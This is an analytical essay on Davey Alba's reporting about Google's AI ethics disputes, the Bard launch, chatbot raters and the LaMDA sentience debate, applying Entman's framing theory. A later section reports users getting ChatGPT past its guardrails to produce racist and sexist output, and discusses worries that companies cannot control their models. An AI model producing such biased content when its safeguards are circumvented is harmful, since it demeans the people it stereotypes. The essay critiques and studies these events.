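# Themes and framing in Davey Alba's reporting on AI ethics and Big Tech

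## Alba's beat and the dispute over ethics at Google

Davey Alba is a technology reporter at Bloomberg News in New York who covers Google and the power of the largest technology companies. She grew up in Manila, moved to the United States in 2010 and studied science journalism at Columbia University. At BuzzFeed News she wrote about AI and won a Livingston Award for a story on Facebook in the Philippines. The New York Times announced in July 2019 that it had hired her to cover disinformation (Roush, *NY Times hires BuzzFeed’s Alba to cover tech*, 2019). Bloomberg announced on 23 March 2022 that she would join in May (Roush, *Bloomberg hires Alba from NY Times to cover Google, Big Tech*, 2022).

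Alba returns to four subjects in her AI stories: Google's rush to release its chatbot Bard, accounts from people inside the company, warnings from researchers who study the harms of AI, and false information online. The background to the Google stories is a dispute that predates her time on the beat, in which the company parted ways with both leaders of its Ethical AI team.

In a 2019 Metro.style profile, excerpted in *NY Times' Alba* (Roush, 2019), Alba said that technology had "infiltrated the systems that run our world" in many invisible ways, and that these "deserve interrogation". She had watched the beat move from gadgets to technology's effects on people, and she approved. A few months later, she told her old university's student paper, The LaSallian, that too few reporters questioned the industry's show of "high-tech progress". The article, *Women in STEM* (2020), also has her describing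 accountability journalism as, among other things, "uncovering abuses". On her website, Alba writes that she combines documents, sources and data analysis to show how decisions inside tech companies affect people's lives and the democratic process. That description already contains much of a frame in which people suffer the effects of company decisions.

### What a frame is

Most researchers start from the definition of framing that the political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) gave in *Framing*. To frame, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a frame need not do all four, and many sentences in a news story do none. Entman's example, the cold war frame in American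 foreign news, presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

A writer's omissions can matter as much as what the writer includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would certainly save 200. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the first. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same choice in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

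Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, since readers bring frames of their own. He also warns that a journalist can follow every rule of objectivity and still pass on one dominant frame, because scattered opposing facts do not amount to a rival interpretation. For example, a company's denial in the twentieth paragraph shows that the company disagrees, but it does not give readers another way to understand the whole affair.

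### AI ethics and AI safety

Reporters who write about the dangers of AI draw on two fields with similar names. One, AI ethics, studies current harms such as bias, labour exploitation, false information and concentrated corporate power. A standard example is Gender Shades, a 2018 project in which Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Simonite (2021) recounts in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that services from companies including IBM and Microsoft were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. The likely reason was that the training photographs, scraped from the web, overrepresented men and white people.

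AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, under control and prevent them from causing large-scale harm. A typical question is whether operators could still correct or switch off a system more capable than themselves if training had given it unintended goals.

After a 2016 conference where she had counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees, Gebru wrote on Facebook, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world." She was worried about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". According to TIME's *Why Timnit Gebru Isn’t Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI's Problems* (2022), her later concerns went beyond biased systems to who has the power to determine AI's future.

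The fields overlap more than that post suggests. Researchers in both want to know what a company learned about a system before releasing it, who tested it, and whether the testers may publish unwelcome results. Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023) looked back at the dispute in the year Google released Bard. It recalled Google's own researchers warning that language models were developing too fast without safeguards, a complaint that a safety researcher could also have made.

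### The team and the paper

Margaret Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016. A year later two colleagues asked her to manage them, and the Ethical AI team grew from there, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. Google had just published its AI Principles, seven commitments that followed an employee revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Several groups at Google worked on what the company called responsible AI, and most were close to the product business. The Ethical AI team, which had about a dozen people, was freer to choose its own research.

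It had some success. Its members devised Model Cards, which describe where an algorithm is likely to fail, and Google's cloud division adopted them. They got Gmail's Smart Reply feature to stop defaulting to "he" for engineers. They also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures and to sell it only to vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose.

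Early on, Gebru and Mitchell complained to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, about harassment and the treatment of women. In 2020 Gebru wanted to study whether Waymo, Google's self-driving car sister company, detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well, and months of legal haggling followed. More than a dozen current and former employees and academics gave Bloomberg this history. A Google spokesman replied that many of the accounts were inaccurate.

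The open break came over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender, Mitchell and four others. The paper examined large language models, which learn the statistical patterns of language from huge collections of text and later became the basis of chatbots. It drew on existing evidence, rather than new experiments, about the energy that training consumes and the difficulty of knowing what is in text scraped from the web on such a scale. It also warned that the models would reproduce the prejudices in that text and the outlook of people privileged enough to be online. It mentioned BERT, a Google model already used in the company's search engine, more than a dozen times.

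In November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the work and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after a transition period. She also wrote to an internal list for women in the research division, telling them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". On 2 December Google ended her employment immediately.

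Google said Gebru had resigned, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed Dean's email to staff in full, alongside Gebru's. Dean wrote that the paper was shared one day before the deadline, when Google required two weeks, and that it ignored later research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He also wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying that the company would not meet. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked only to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday. Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google had not enforced the two-week rule evenly. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and others in the field told Simonite that authors normally fix missing citations by revising.

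The emails show that Gebru did offer to leave, conditionally and at a later date. Google chose the date, and Kacholia cited as one reason Gebru's message to the women's list, which Kacholia said showed "behavior inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". A resignation that the employer brings forward because of the employee's conduct is hard to distinguish from a dismissal, and "dismissal" seems the fairer word, though Google still rejected it in June 2021. Simonite could not establish who had wanted the paper stopped, or why. One Google employee told him that resistance to research grew as it came closer to search and advertising, while others suspected a turf war with other responsible AI groups.

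Entman's four functions help show how far apart the two sides were. Gebru saw the problem as the suppression of research, caused by a mixture of racism, sexism and censorship. She blamed Google's leaders and looked to outside pressure as the remedy. She reminded colleagues of what the Congressional Black Caucus had achieved on diversity figures, and asked on Twitter about whistleblower protection for ethics researchers. Dean described a weak paper whose authors had not waited for the reviewers, and he treated the existing review process as a sufficient remedy. He passed hardly any moral judgement on Gebru, and expressed regret and respect for her decision.

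### Mitchell's dismissal and the reorganisation

After Gebru's departure, Mitchell used a script to pull notes on incidents she considered discriminatory from her company email, according to Simonite's sources inside Google. The company locked her out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, citing the "exfiltration" of confidential documents. It later also cited private data of other employees. Mitchell's lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". Both statements can be true, and the dispute is over which one explains the firing.

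A day earlier, Google had put most of its responsible AI staff under Marian Croak, an engineering vice president who had until then looked after the reliability of the company's sites. Croak would report to Dean, and Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers. Nico Grant and Dina Bass broke the news for Bloomberg, in a story that Fortune republished. "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" Croak asked in the video announcing her appointment. She called for a more diplomatic conversation in a field full of conflict. Mitchell's dismissal the next day spoiled the fresh start for many on the team.

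A Google spokesman told Bloomberg that hundreds of people worked on responsible AI, that they had produced more than 200 publications in a year, and that the company was continuing to expand the work. Dean apologised for not handling Gebru's exit with more sensitivity, but he also gave lawyers a permanent role in sensitive research. One researcher, Nicholas Carlini, had already complained internally that company lawyers had toned down another paper on language models. Google could employ more researchers and still restrict what they published, so a larger staff would not refute the critics' main charge. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women, left for Apple. In May 2021 Google announced that large language models would play a bigger part in its search engine and voice assistant.

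### Who reported it

Alba was on the disinformation beat at the Times throughout the dispute, and she seems to have written nothing about it in 2020 or 2021. Her colleagues Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) reported the story on 3 December, and *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren’t Racist?* (Metz, 2021) was a longer piece on both of the dismissed women. Shelly Banjo and Mark Bergen wrote about Gebru for Bloomberg in December 2020, and Grant and Bass reported on Croak in February 2021. A Google News list of the early coverage also includes articles by Karen Hao, Zoe Schiffer and Rob Copeland.

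The first reporters framed the dispute in different ways. Metz and Wakabayashi opened with Gebru's statement that Google had fired her after she criticised its minority hiring and the biases in AI systems, which leads readers towards a story about discrimination at work. The December Bloomberg story, which NDTV carried, gave more weight to a week of wrangling over the paper and so leads them towards a story about a company controlling its researchers, though Gebru thought the dispute was about both.

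By the time Alba started at Bloomberg, the reporters on the beat had changed. Bloomberg announced her arrival in the same memo as Bergen's move from covering Google to covering technology and climate change. Grant had gone the other way, from Bloomberg to the Times, to cover Google. Alba wrote about the dismissals only later, as background to other stories. In April 2023 she and Julia Love published their investigation of Bard, a chatbot built on the kind of model that Gebru and her co-authors had warned about.

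## Insiders and internal documents: Google's haste with Bard

### The April 2023 investigation

Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of Alba and Love's investigation, opens with reactions from employees whom Google had asked to test Bard shortly before it opened to the public in March. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". One employee wrote that Bard regularly answered questions about how to land a plane with advice that would lead to a crash, and another thought its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". Alba and Love had screenshots of the internal discussion, other internal documents, and interviews with 18 current and former workers.

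Their account of the decision starts in late 2022, when Google had done much of the research behind chatbots but had been wary of putting the technology into its main products, partly for ethical reasons, employees said. After ChatGPT appeared in November, Google's leaders declared a "code red", a state of competitive alarm, and thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". The code red was already public by April. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) had cited a New York Times report on it and on a proposed "green lane" that would shorten the assessment of potential harms.

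In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the responsible innovation group, which checks products against the company's AI Principles. Google scores a product's readiness for release in several categories. Engineers still had to reach 100 per cent on child safety, but Gennai suggested that a lower score might be enough on fairness, the company's term for reducing bias: "On 'fairness,' we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something." Alba and Love do not explain how Google calculated the score, so it does not show that 15 or 20 per cent of Bard's answers were biased. Still, Gennai was preparing her reviewers to accept a lower standard for the sake of speed.

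In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong. The next month, reviewers on Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard might do harm and should not be released yet. Gennai overruled them, according to people who knew of the episode. Bard opened to the public soon afterwards.

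Gennai replied that the decision was not solely hers. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. She thus confirmed that her team had raised risks, but she did not say what happened to its conclusion that Bard was not ready.

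A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in it. Alba and Love point out that the responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes. Google had promised in 2021 to double its ethics staff, and we cannot tell from three departures whether it had kept that promise.

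Some employees told the reporters that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Others thought the public should have new technology as early as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, saw "some positive changes coming out of 'code red'". Another former employee said that before the code red, even Google's engineers could struggle to access the company's most advanced models.

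### How the story frames the launch

Three of Entman's four functions are easy to find here. The problem is that a trusted search company is giving people poor information while its ethics staff lose influence. The causes are competition from ChatGPT and the decision by Google's leaders to answer it within months. The moral judgement is in the headline's "ethical lapses" and in the sentence that follows the testers' warnings: "Google launched Bard anyway." Alba and Love don't propose a remedy, the fourth function, but they report that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for many products. Most readers would probably conclude that reviewers need the power to stop a release.

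Another reporter could have used the same interviews to write about a slow company that finally released a chatbot, labelled it honestly and began learning from its users, though that article would still have had to address the risk evaluation. The published article includes material for this version in Gennai's statement, Nemade's remarks and the views of satisfied employees, but the material is too scattered to form what Entman would call a rival interpretation.

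### What the sources could know

The story draws on eighteen sources, but the number supporting each claim varies. More than a dozen people described the removal of Gebru and Mitchell as a turning point. Two said ethics reviews were mostly voluntary, with exceptions for research papers, cloud products and sensitive subjects such as biometrics. One said managers had discouraged work on fairness so persistently that it affected a performance review. It is unclear how many people described the overruled evaluation.

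Most of the sources are anonymous, and they had reason to be. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study based on 25 interviews with ethics workers at technology companies, found that individuals bore the risks of the job, which particularly harmed workers from marginalised backgrounds. After Gebru's dismissal, a group of Google employees had asked Congress to protect AI ethics whistleblowers, as VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported. Anonymity brings out facts that nobody would otherwise disclose, but readers cannot judge whether a source witnessed the events or bears a grudge, and have to trust that the reporters and their editors checked.

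Readers can check what a named source was in a position to know. Mitchell, who said ethics staff felt "really unsupported", had lost her job two years before Bard's launch, and Nemade had worked on Google's chatbots only until 2020, so neither saw the decision to launch Bard from inside. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, stayed until February 2023, but his complaint was about publishing. He had co-written a paper on the mathematical limits of large models, and after Google questioned his taking part under its name, he used his academic affiliation instead.

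The documents are firmer evidence than the insiders' accounts, but they establish narrower facts. A screenshot can show what a tester wrote. The 7,000 views show how widely a message was seen, but they are weak evidence of how many readers agreed with it.

One objection is that unhappy people are more likely to talk to reporters, and that 18 sources is a tiny number at a company whose parent had just cut about 12,000 jobs. I think this seriously weakens the claim that the ethics group was "disempowered and demoralized", because that describes the mood of a whole group and nobody surveyed it. It weakens the account of the risk evaluation much less, because that was a single event and Gennai partly confirmed it.

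A second objection is that Alba and Love name nobody whom Bard injured. The alarming answers came from tests before the launch, and Google said it had strengthened the guardrails. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists Bloomberg's story under a factual error in a promotional video for Bard. The story is evidence that Google accepted a risk its own reviewers had described. One can criticise that decision even if Bard injured nobody, but it is not evidence of how dangerous Bard was in use.

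### The raters and Ed Stackhouse

In July, Alba's reporting shifted from Google's employees to the contract workers who graded Bard's answers. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported that thousands of raters worked on Bard for outside companies including Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour. Six current contractors told her that their workloads had grown and their tasks had become more complex as Google raced OpenAI. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer.

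Under the guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using "current knowledge or quick web search", and they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. One sample answer dated Michael Jackson's film *Moonwalker* to 1983, five years too early, which the guidelines treated as minor. A quick check is reasonable for a film's date, but another example concerned evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, where relying on a quick check is worrying.

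Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, that ratings "don't directly impact the output" of its models, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. The raters could not contradict this because they did not know where the answers came from or where their scores went. The documents therefore show the conditions of the work, but the workers only inferred the effect on Bard's accuracy.

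Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, made that inference publicly in May, when he wrote to Congress that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. This makes him a whistleblower, a person who reports a suspected danger to an authority or the public. An insider who describes low morale to a reporter is not necessarily one. Stackhouse gave his name, which exposed him to retaliation but let others test his account. He also had an interest in the matter, because he was a union member campaigning for better pay.

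On 31 May Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters, citing "business conditions". The Alphabet Workers Union (2023) filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board on 14 June, naming Google and Appen as joint employers. Google told Alba that it was "simply not the employer of any of these workers". On 23 June Appen told the six that they would return with back pay, according to the union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). The board could not have ruled on the charges in nine days, so the reinstatement does not prove that the firings were illegal, though it casts some doubt on Appen's explanation.

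The dispute was already public when Alba wrote about it. Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) had cited an interview in The Register in which Stackhouse said that raters might get two minutes for something that took 15 minutes to verify. Alba added the guidelines and the accounts of other workers. Some at Accenture had written creative responses for Bard and then briefly had to review obscene and graphic prompts. In September, *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (Stackhouse, 2023) gave the pay as $14.50 an hour and said that an automated system could lock slow raters out of their accounts. In July, Google had disputed the raters' description of automatic flagging.

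Later events suggest that discontent among the raters went beyond a few workers at one contractor. Alphabet, Google's parent company, ended its Appen contracts in March 2024, which the Alphabet Workers Union estimated affected at least 2,000 workers (*Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation*, 2024). At GlobalLogic, another contractor, about 1,400 people rated Google's AI, and a prominent union organiser lost his job there in February 2025, according to The Nation (2025). AFP reported that almost 250 people working on Gemini, as Bard is now called, lost their GlobalLogic jobs that September after several had complained about pay.

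### Doubts on Discord

Alba's October story drew on a less secret source, an invitation-only Discord chat that Google ran for heavy users of Bard. Two participants showed Bloomberg dozens of messages from July to October. In *Google insiders are slamming Bard for not being worth it*, Alba (2023) quoted Dominik Rabiej, a senior product manager for Bard, as saying he did not trust a language model's output unless he could verify it independently. Cathy Pearl, who worked on the user experience, asked what such models were "truly useful for".

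Fortune's headline for the story is too strong. Rabiej recommended Bard for brainstorming and coding, since programmers would check whether the code worked. Tris Warkentin, another manager, wrote that Bard had improved "quite a bit since launch". Alba reported that most of the discussion was enthusiastic about Bard and AI. Google called the debate "routine and unsurprising", which seems fair. These employees were writing to a community of almost 9,000 people, and Google already warned users that Bard might be inaccurate.

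When a member raised concerns about Project Nimbus, a contract to supply Israel's military with AI tools, the moderators swiftly banned that person and told the others to avoid politics and "sensitive topics". Another user asked why Google relied on "underpaid and overworked contractors", and Warkentin replied that human refinement was critical. Google had told Alba in July that raters were only one of several means of improving Bard, which is compatible with Warkentin's reply but makes the raters sound less important.

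### The publisher document

A May 2025 Bloomberg story about Google's use of websites in AI search drew on a document that became public in court, not through a leak. It was an exhibit at the remedies hearings in the government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. Bloomberg published the story on 19 May, and TipRanks credits it to Alba and Love. NDTV ran an unsigned copy, *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*. A week earlier, Tobitt (2025) had described the same slides in a Press Gazette article, *How Google forced publishers to accept AI scraping*.

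Chetna Bindra, a product executive in Google Search, wrote the document in April 2024, a month before Google widely introduced AI-generated answers in its American search results. Bindra listed ways publishers could keep their pages out of AI features while remaining in search, but recommended that Google offer "no new controls", point publishers to an existing setting called "no snippet", and "silently update" with no public announcement. That setting also removes a page's summary from search results, which makes people less likely to click on the link.

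A Google spokesperson called the document "an early-stage list of options" that did not reflect "feasibility or actual decisions". Liz Reid, the head of search, gave a possible reason for the decision when she testified that separate opt-outs would require separate models for different features, at great cost. The spokesperson's answer is weaker, because Google then introduced no new controls and pointed Press Gazette to "no snippet" that November.

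Tobitt's account also corrects a detail. Alba and Love apply the phrase "hard red line" to the general rule that publishers who appear in search must also supply content for its AI features. The slides used it for one option, which would have let publishers withhold their pages from "grounding", the practice of having a model consult web pages as it answers. Alba and Love's broader claim about the rule still holds.

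An exhibit like this is better evidence of what a company considered than an anonymous interview. It has an author and a date, Google did not dispute that it was genuine, and other reporters could read it. But it is only part of the record, because lawyers choose exhibits to help them win.

### How others used the stories

Outlets that picked up the stories tended to drop qualifications. PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot* described employees begging on the basis of a single "please". Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* left out Google's replies. InsideHook did mention the employees who considered the safety checks sufficient. Alba discussed the April story on the Los Angeles radio station KCRW, and the programme's summary, Brand's *Google rush-released its AI. Some employees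 say it’s unsafe* (2023), kept the qualifier "some".

Legislators raised the same concerns but relied on other reporting. Senator Warner questioned Google about a medical model that hospitals were testing, and cited a New York Times article of 7 April on the industry's haste (Office of Senator Warner, 2023). In that article, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop Bard. The blog post *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reproduces the passage. The Times therefore reported the central event nearly two weeks before Bloomberg did. In September, Senator Edward Markey and seven colleagues asked nine companies about the treatment of data workers. Their letter cites the union and Fast Company for the raters' complaints (Office of Senator Markey, 2023).

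In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can weaken ethics reviewers even when their posts and procedures survive. For Google, he relied on the 2020 and 2021 dismissals and later restructuring rather than on the Bard investigation. He worked alone from public sources, which he acknowledged could not show how the companies made decisions internally. His study supports Alba and Love's interpretation, but it is not independent evidence about what happened to the risk evaluation.

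In early 2024, Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers of the Nazi era. *Former Google employee*, from the conservative outlet Fox Business, quoted an anonymous former employee who blamed shortcuts taken after the code red. Echoing Bloomberg's report, the source said that reviewers had called the chatbot unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses before sending the product up to leadership. Google dismissed these as "old claims" from one person. The source may have been one of Bloomberg's 18 sources, so the account does not count as independent confirmation.

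The source's claim that Google had stopped caring about fairness also explains the pictures badly. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said that engineers had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and failed to allow for cases where it plainly should not. That sounds more like a clumsy attempt at fairness that nobody had tested properly than like indifference to bias. Inadequate testing could reconcile the two accounts.

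### Later accounts

Wired's 2025 history of the race, based on interviews with more than 50 current and former employees, supports the claim of haste. According to Quartz's summary, Google gave the team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the Gemini app, said on the record that the company demanded "quality over speed, but fast".

Bard's mistakes no longer reflect the state of Google's models. By 2025, Gemini models were among the top-ranked on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, and their use in programming alone was enough to answer Pearl's question about usefulness. Rabiej had recommended Bard for code because a person would check it. Today's models can write, run and correct programs themselves, and one complaint inside Google is that the company gave coding too little priority while defending search from ChatGPT.

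That complaint comes from Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), which draws on half a dozen current and former employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Some blamed the low morale on a military contract, and others on the strain of always being a step behind. Google disputed that morale was delaying its models. It said that fewer AI staff were leaving than a year before and that over 90 per cent of people offered AI jobs accepted. Those figures are useful, but unhappy employees may still stay. The unhappiness in 2026 also had largely different causes, so it does not confirm what the ethics staff felt in 2023.

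The public record is a better check on whether Google still released models before finishing its safety paperwork, because anyone can consult it without an insider's help. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the kind of document Gebru and Mitchell's team had devised. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that a six-page version followed three weeks later, and that the lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" a commitment Google had made to governments.

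## Expert judgement: ethics researchers and the question of which harms come first

Alba relies on insiders to describe what Google did, but she turns mainly to researchers outside the company to judge which of AI's dangers matter most. These researchers dominate one of her first AI stories for Bloomberg, *Google Debate Over ‘Sentient’ Bots Overshadows Deeper AI Issues* (2022). ITPro Today and the South China Morning Post both reprinted it without her name, the latter under the headline *Google debate over sentient AI overshadows more pressing issues*. But *Media*, the linguist Bender's list of press appearances, attributes the story to Alba and dates it 14 June 2022, about a month after Alba was due to start at Bloomberg.

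### The story about LaMDA

Three days earlier, Tiku (2022) had reported on Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. After long conversations with LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, Lemoine had concluded that it was sentient and should have rights. Google put him on leave for sharing confidential information and said the evidence did not support his conclusion.

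Alba gives more space to whether people should be discussing Lemoine's claim at all than to whether he was right. Researchers told her the debate distracted from bias, the exploitation of the people who help train AI, and the power of a few companies over the technology. Gebru complained on Twitter that everyone had "spent the whole weekend discussing sentience" instead of the harms these companies do.

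Bender called the debate over sentience a "sideshow" and had three worries about it. The more companies sell their software as intelligent, the more readily people accept it in areas such as hiring and grading, where it can reproduce old prejudices. Talk of sentience also hides the human moderators who clean up after automated systems, some of them in reportedly inhumane conditions. And it lets companies shift blame onto their products.

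For the last point Alba used an error from 2015, when Google Photos labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". Google apologised, but three years later it admitted that it had not improved the system and had only erased results for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey". Bender said that if people had believed in sentient software, the company could have blamed the software. The case is good evidence of bias and of a superficial repair, but it is weaker evidence for Bender's prediction about what companies might do, because Google did accept responsibility.

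Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed to COMPAS, an algorithm that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS rated Black people as higher risks even when they did not go on to commit crimes. Edelson complained that nobody can question or challenge "the algorithm". This lets people avoid responsibility whether or not anybody thinks COMPAS has feelings.

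The story includes a proposed remedy, unlike the later Bard investigation. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wanted Google to open LaMDA to outside researchers, who at the time could respond only to what Google or Lemoine chose to release.

### Why Lemoine got less credit than later insiders

Lemoine belonged to Google's Responsible AI team, according to Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy*. Ten months later, Alba based an investigation on warnings from people doing similar work. Lemoine's internal report was more cautious than the headlines about him. On whether LaMDA was sentient, he had written, "We can't answer that question definitively at this point".

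Still, Alba had good reason to treat Lemoine differently from the insiders of 2023. They described events that someone at Google could witness, such as a meeting or an overruled risk evaluation, and Gennai confirmed part of their account. Lemoine's job gave him access to LaMDA but no special means of finding out whether it felt anything. Once he published the conversations, outsiders could read them and draw their own conclusions. He also said his belief was religious, not scientific.

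Max Kreminski, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Alba that if LaMDA was like other language models, it would not learn from its conversations because its weights (the numbers it had learned in training) were frozen. It would also have no long-term storage and so could not "think" in the background. The point about storage is now dated, since many AI systems save notes and return to them later. Whether consciousness requires such memory is a question for philosophers and neuroscientists, and Alba quoted none. Elsewhere, the philosophers Curtis and Savulescu wrote in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* that if Lemoine were right, it would be a milestone in human history.

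Alba was also easier on Google here than she would be in 2023. The company told her that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns, and that hundreds of people had talked to LaMDA without making claims like his. She reported this without asking how free the reviewers were to disagree. She may have been easier on Google because outside experts agreed with the company this time.

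The contrast between Lemoine and the critics of bias was also less clear than it looked in June. By late July Google had fired him, and Prater (2022) reported in *Google's AI chatbot* that Lemoine considered the chatbot racist and biased as well as sentient.

### Two readings of ChatGPT's failures

Alba returned to bias in December, within days of ChatGPT's release. In *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails*, Alba (2022) credited OpenAI with trying to make the chatbot refuse inappropriate requests, then described failures. Steven Piantadosi of the University of California, Berkeley, got the chatbot to write code that classed only white or Asian men as good scientists. Another user got song lyrics saying that a woman in a lab coat was probably there to clean the floor.

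Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell whom Google dismissed) blamed ChatGPT's biased answers on prejudices in the word patterns it learns and uses to write. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that users give such answers a "thumbs down". Piantadosi thought this put the burden on the wrong people, and wanted the company to look seriously at "the architecture, training data and goals".

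Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who often writes about AI safety, discussed the same kind of failure that month in his essay *Perhaps It Is A Bad Thing That The World's Leading AI Companies Cannot Control Their AIs*. He was troubled that OpenAI had tried hard to prevent offensive answers, by training its chatbot on human ratings of its behaviour, and that users had got round the training almost at once. The offensive answers themselves did not trouble him much. If a company could not control a chatbot, he saw little reason to trust the same methods with a far more capable system.

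In Entman's terms, Alba and Alexander defined different problems from the same evidence. Alba saw discrimination, to be remedied by a company that cared more about ethics, while Alexander saw a lack of control that good intentions would not fix. The difference matters in practice because a company could control a chatbot perfectly and still not care whether it was fair. Yet Piantadosi and Alexander both thought that correcting bad answers as they appeared would leave the cause in place, as Google's treatment of the word "gorilla" did. The AI Incident Database lists Alba's newsletter under "Users Bypassed ChatGPT's Content Filters with Ease", a title closer to Alexander's reading than to hers.

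### Two passages in the Bard investigation

Alba returned to the contrast between distant and present dangers in the April 2023 investigation that Insurance Journal reprinted. She and Love wrote that when Google's managers discuss ethics in public, they tend to describe hypothetical futures with "an all-powerful technology that cannot be controlled by human beings". They compared this unfavourably with discussing everyday situations that could already be harmful, and added that "some in the field" saw such talk as a form of marketing.

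They named none of these critics and quoted no manager talking this way. The Google representatives in the article spoke of AI Principles, guardrails and disclaimers. The suspicion of marketing is reasonable, because a company that warns of its product's enormous power is also advertising it, but the warning can still be correct. People with nothing to sell were worried too. In a survey of machine learning researchers that Hoes and Gilardi cite in the study discussed below, the median respondent saw a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

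Earlier in the same article, Alba and Love reported that people building AI outnumbered those focused on safety by 30 to 1, according to a presentation by the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation. They used the ratio to illustrate how lonely it can be to voice concerns in a large organisation, but did not explain who counted as a safety researcher. If the count covered only people working on the control of advanced systems, it left out the ethics staff the article was about.

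The figure does fit the story in another way. A safety researcher would have had as much reason as an ethics researcher to object when Gennai overruled her reviewers, and Bard's dangerous advice on landing a plane was a concern for both fields. Alba and Love treated uncontrollable AI mainly as something companies talk about to avoid other subjects, and so passed over people who would probably have supported their main complaint.

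### Who the experts are

The table lists the researchers and ethics specialists whom Alba named in three stories. It leaves out Nemade, who managed products, and Stackhouse, who rated answers.

| Story | Named experts | Google Photos error |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, June 2022 | Bender, Edelson, Riedl, Kreminski, Bart Selman, Jana Eggers, Gebru (from Twitter) | Yes |
| Bard's launch, April 2023 | Margaret Mitchell, El-Mhamdi, Meredith Whittaker, Nyalleng Moorosi | Yes |
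| Bard's raters, July 2023 | Bender, Edelson, Alex Hanna | No |

That makes twelve people, with Bender and Edelson appearing twice. Six of the twelve had worked at Google. Four have ties to the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Gebru founded it, Moorosi and Hanna worked there when Alba quoted them, and DAIR's *Emily M. Bender* lists Bender as a faculty affiliate.

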